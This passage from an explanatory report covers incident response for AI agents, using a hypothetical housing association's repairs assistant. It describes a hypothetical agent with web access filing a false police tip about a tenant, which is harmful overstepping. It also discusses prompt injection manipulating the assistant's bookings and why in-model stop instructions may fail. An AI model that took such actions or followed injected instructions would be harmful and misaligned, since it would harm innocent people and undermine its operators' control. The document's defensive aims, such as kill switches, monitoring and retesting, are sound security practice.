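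Switching off a tool is usually the fastest way to limit the damage. For agents, the Coalition recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. In its example division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and legal staff advise. The housing association has no AI engineer, but it could authorise whoever is on duty to disable the assistant's booking account immediately, and require consultation only before shutting down the whole service.

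The switch should work outside the model. Telling the assistant to stop booking may not work, because its input may already contain an attacker's instructions. If the booking system refuses the assistant's account, no wording can get around that. Staff should also try the switch during a quiet week, because they may find that tenants have no other way to report a burst pipe. OWASP's adoption model mentions switches that pause an agent only in its description of governance level 3, the highest. But disabling the repairs assistant's account takes minutes and should be among the first controls, well before dashboards and automated policies.

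Some containment steps can destroy evidence. Disabling the booking account leaves the logs intact, so staff can do it immediately. Clearing an assistant's memory may erase the injected instruction, so the Coalition advises copying the memory first. Afterwards, the team has to find out which decisions the manipulated model influenced. The association would have to check every booking made since the injection arrived, including those that look normal.

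Buyers also need a way to report security incidents to the supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) warns that ordinary support staff won't treat a report of inconsistent model output as a security incident. It recommends agreeing in advance on escalation criteria, response times and a contact who understands prompt injection. The contract should also state each side's duties, since the Coalition's framework makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and the customer responsible for filtering in its own application and detecting incidents.

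### Testing again after an update

Like the hotel firm, the association should retest its assistant after every change and on a schedule. Scheduled tests matter even for a pinned model because, according to FINOS, providers may silently make other changes, including new instructions and different default settings.

Small tests can mislead. Suppose 2 of 100 test injections succeed against the old version of the repairs assistant and 6 of 100 against the new one. The new version looks three times worse, but if both had the same true rate of 4%, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. If 20 of 1,000 succeeded against the old version and 60 of 1,000 against the new one, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. A program can run 1,000 attempts overnight, provided the assistant is connected to a copy of the booking system so that no real plumbers are booked.

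The association also has to decide beforehand what it will do if a test gives a worse result. On the cloud platform, it can stay on the old version until the provider retires it. It can't do this with Copilot, so it has to choose between restricting the files Copilot can search, turning off the affected feature and accepting the risk until the next test.

### When a slower repair time is an improvement

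Managers often judge security teams by how quickly they fix flaws, but this can mislead because the median time to fix a flaw can rise while teams fix a larger share of them. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that the company's customers had resolved 38.4% of the high-risk flaws that testers found in AI systems, 17 percentage points more than the year before. Over the same period, the median time to resolve such a flaw rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt sells penetration testing, so it has an interest in describing AI as risky, and its figures cover organisations that pay for tests.

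Cobalt's explanation is that teams fixed the easy flaws in 2025 and moved on in 2026 to harder ones, which need a redesign, help from a supplier or a retrained model. This could raise the median repair time even if the easy repairs took no longer than before. Suppose an organisation has 100 high-risk AI findings each year. In 2025 it fixes the 21 easiest, with a median repair time of 19 days. In 2026 it fixes 21 similar flaws in the same times, plus 17 harder ones that take more than two months each. The median of the 38 repairs is midway between the 19th and 20th fastest. If those took 35 and 37 days, the median is 36 days.

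The same two medians could also come from a team that had become slower at everything. To tell the difference, a manager would have to compare repair times for the same kind of flaw in both years. The median leaves out flaws that are still open, and most flaws in Cobalt's data are. A team could therefore improve its median by leaving difficult flaws open.

Repair deadlines are a poor measure as well. In Cobalt's data, 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines, while 15% of the staff who do the work agreed. Cobalt attributes the gap to leaders underestimating how hard AI systems are to fix. Leaders may also see reports in which a ticket counts as closed once somebody has added a filter.

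Prompt injection, the most frequent type of flaw in Cobalt's AI tests, needs different metrics because "resolved" has no firm meaning for it. Microsoft points out that responders normally confirm a fix by showing that the same input no longer produces the bad output, and that this method fails when a model's answers vary. For the repairs assistant, the association could report the share of test injections that succeed, how long staff take to notice one and how long they take to disable booking. It should also report the number and age of open flaws, who accepted each risk and the date of the next review.

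### Incidents without an attacker

An agent can cause an incident without being attacked, as the accounting agent did when it got stuck in a loop. Suppose the housing association let its repairs assistant use the web, and the assistant submitted a false tip about a tenant through a police force's public form. If nobody noticed for two months, detectives could waste time on the tip or suspect somebody innocent.

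Incident plans often have no clear place for this kind of event. The Coalition's framework lists "Rogue Agentic AI", an agent that takes unexpected actions, as a type of incident and gives the mild example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". None of its six sample playbooks covers such an agent, because they all start from an attack. SANS assigns prompt injection, data theft and model theft to the security team, and harmful bias, hallucination and legal liability to legal or risk staff. A false police tip fits neither list well. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the OWASP paper that introduced the adoption model, favours joint incident response by safety and security teams, which would at least prevent each team from assuming that the other was handling the incident.

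A joint response can't begin until somebody notices the problem. Most security alerts detect signs of an intruder, and an agent with permission to use the web shows no such signs when it fills in a public form. A team can also monitor what its agents send outside the organisation. The association's log already records tool calls, so a program could list every outgoing message, form and booking, and the assistant's owner could read a sample each Friday. If the owner recognised the false tip in that sample, the delay would be a week at most instead of two months. For an agent with thousands of outgoing actions a day, a sample would probably miss a single false tip, so the team would need to restrict the agent to approved websites or require a person's approval before it contacts a new one.

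The playbook for such an incident should begin with disabling the tool and keeping the log, as it would after an attack. The team should then contact whoever received the message, since the police can't correct their records until they know that the tip was false. Resetting or patching the agent wouldn't withdraw the tip. The team should also test whether the agent does the same thing in similar situations, and treat the cause as unresolved until it knows, even if the agent has behaved normally since.
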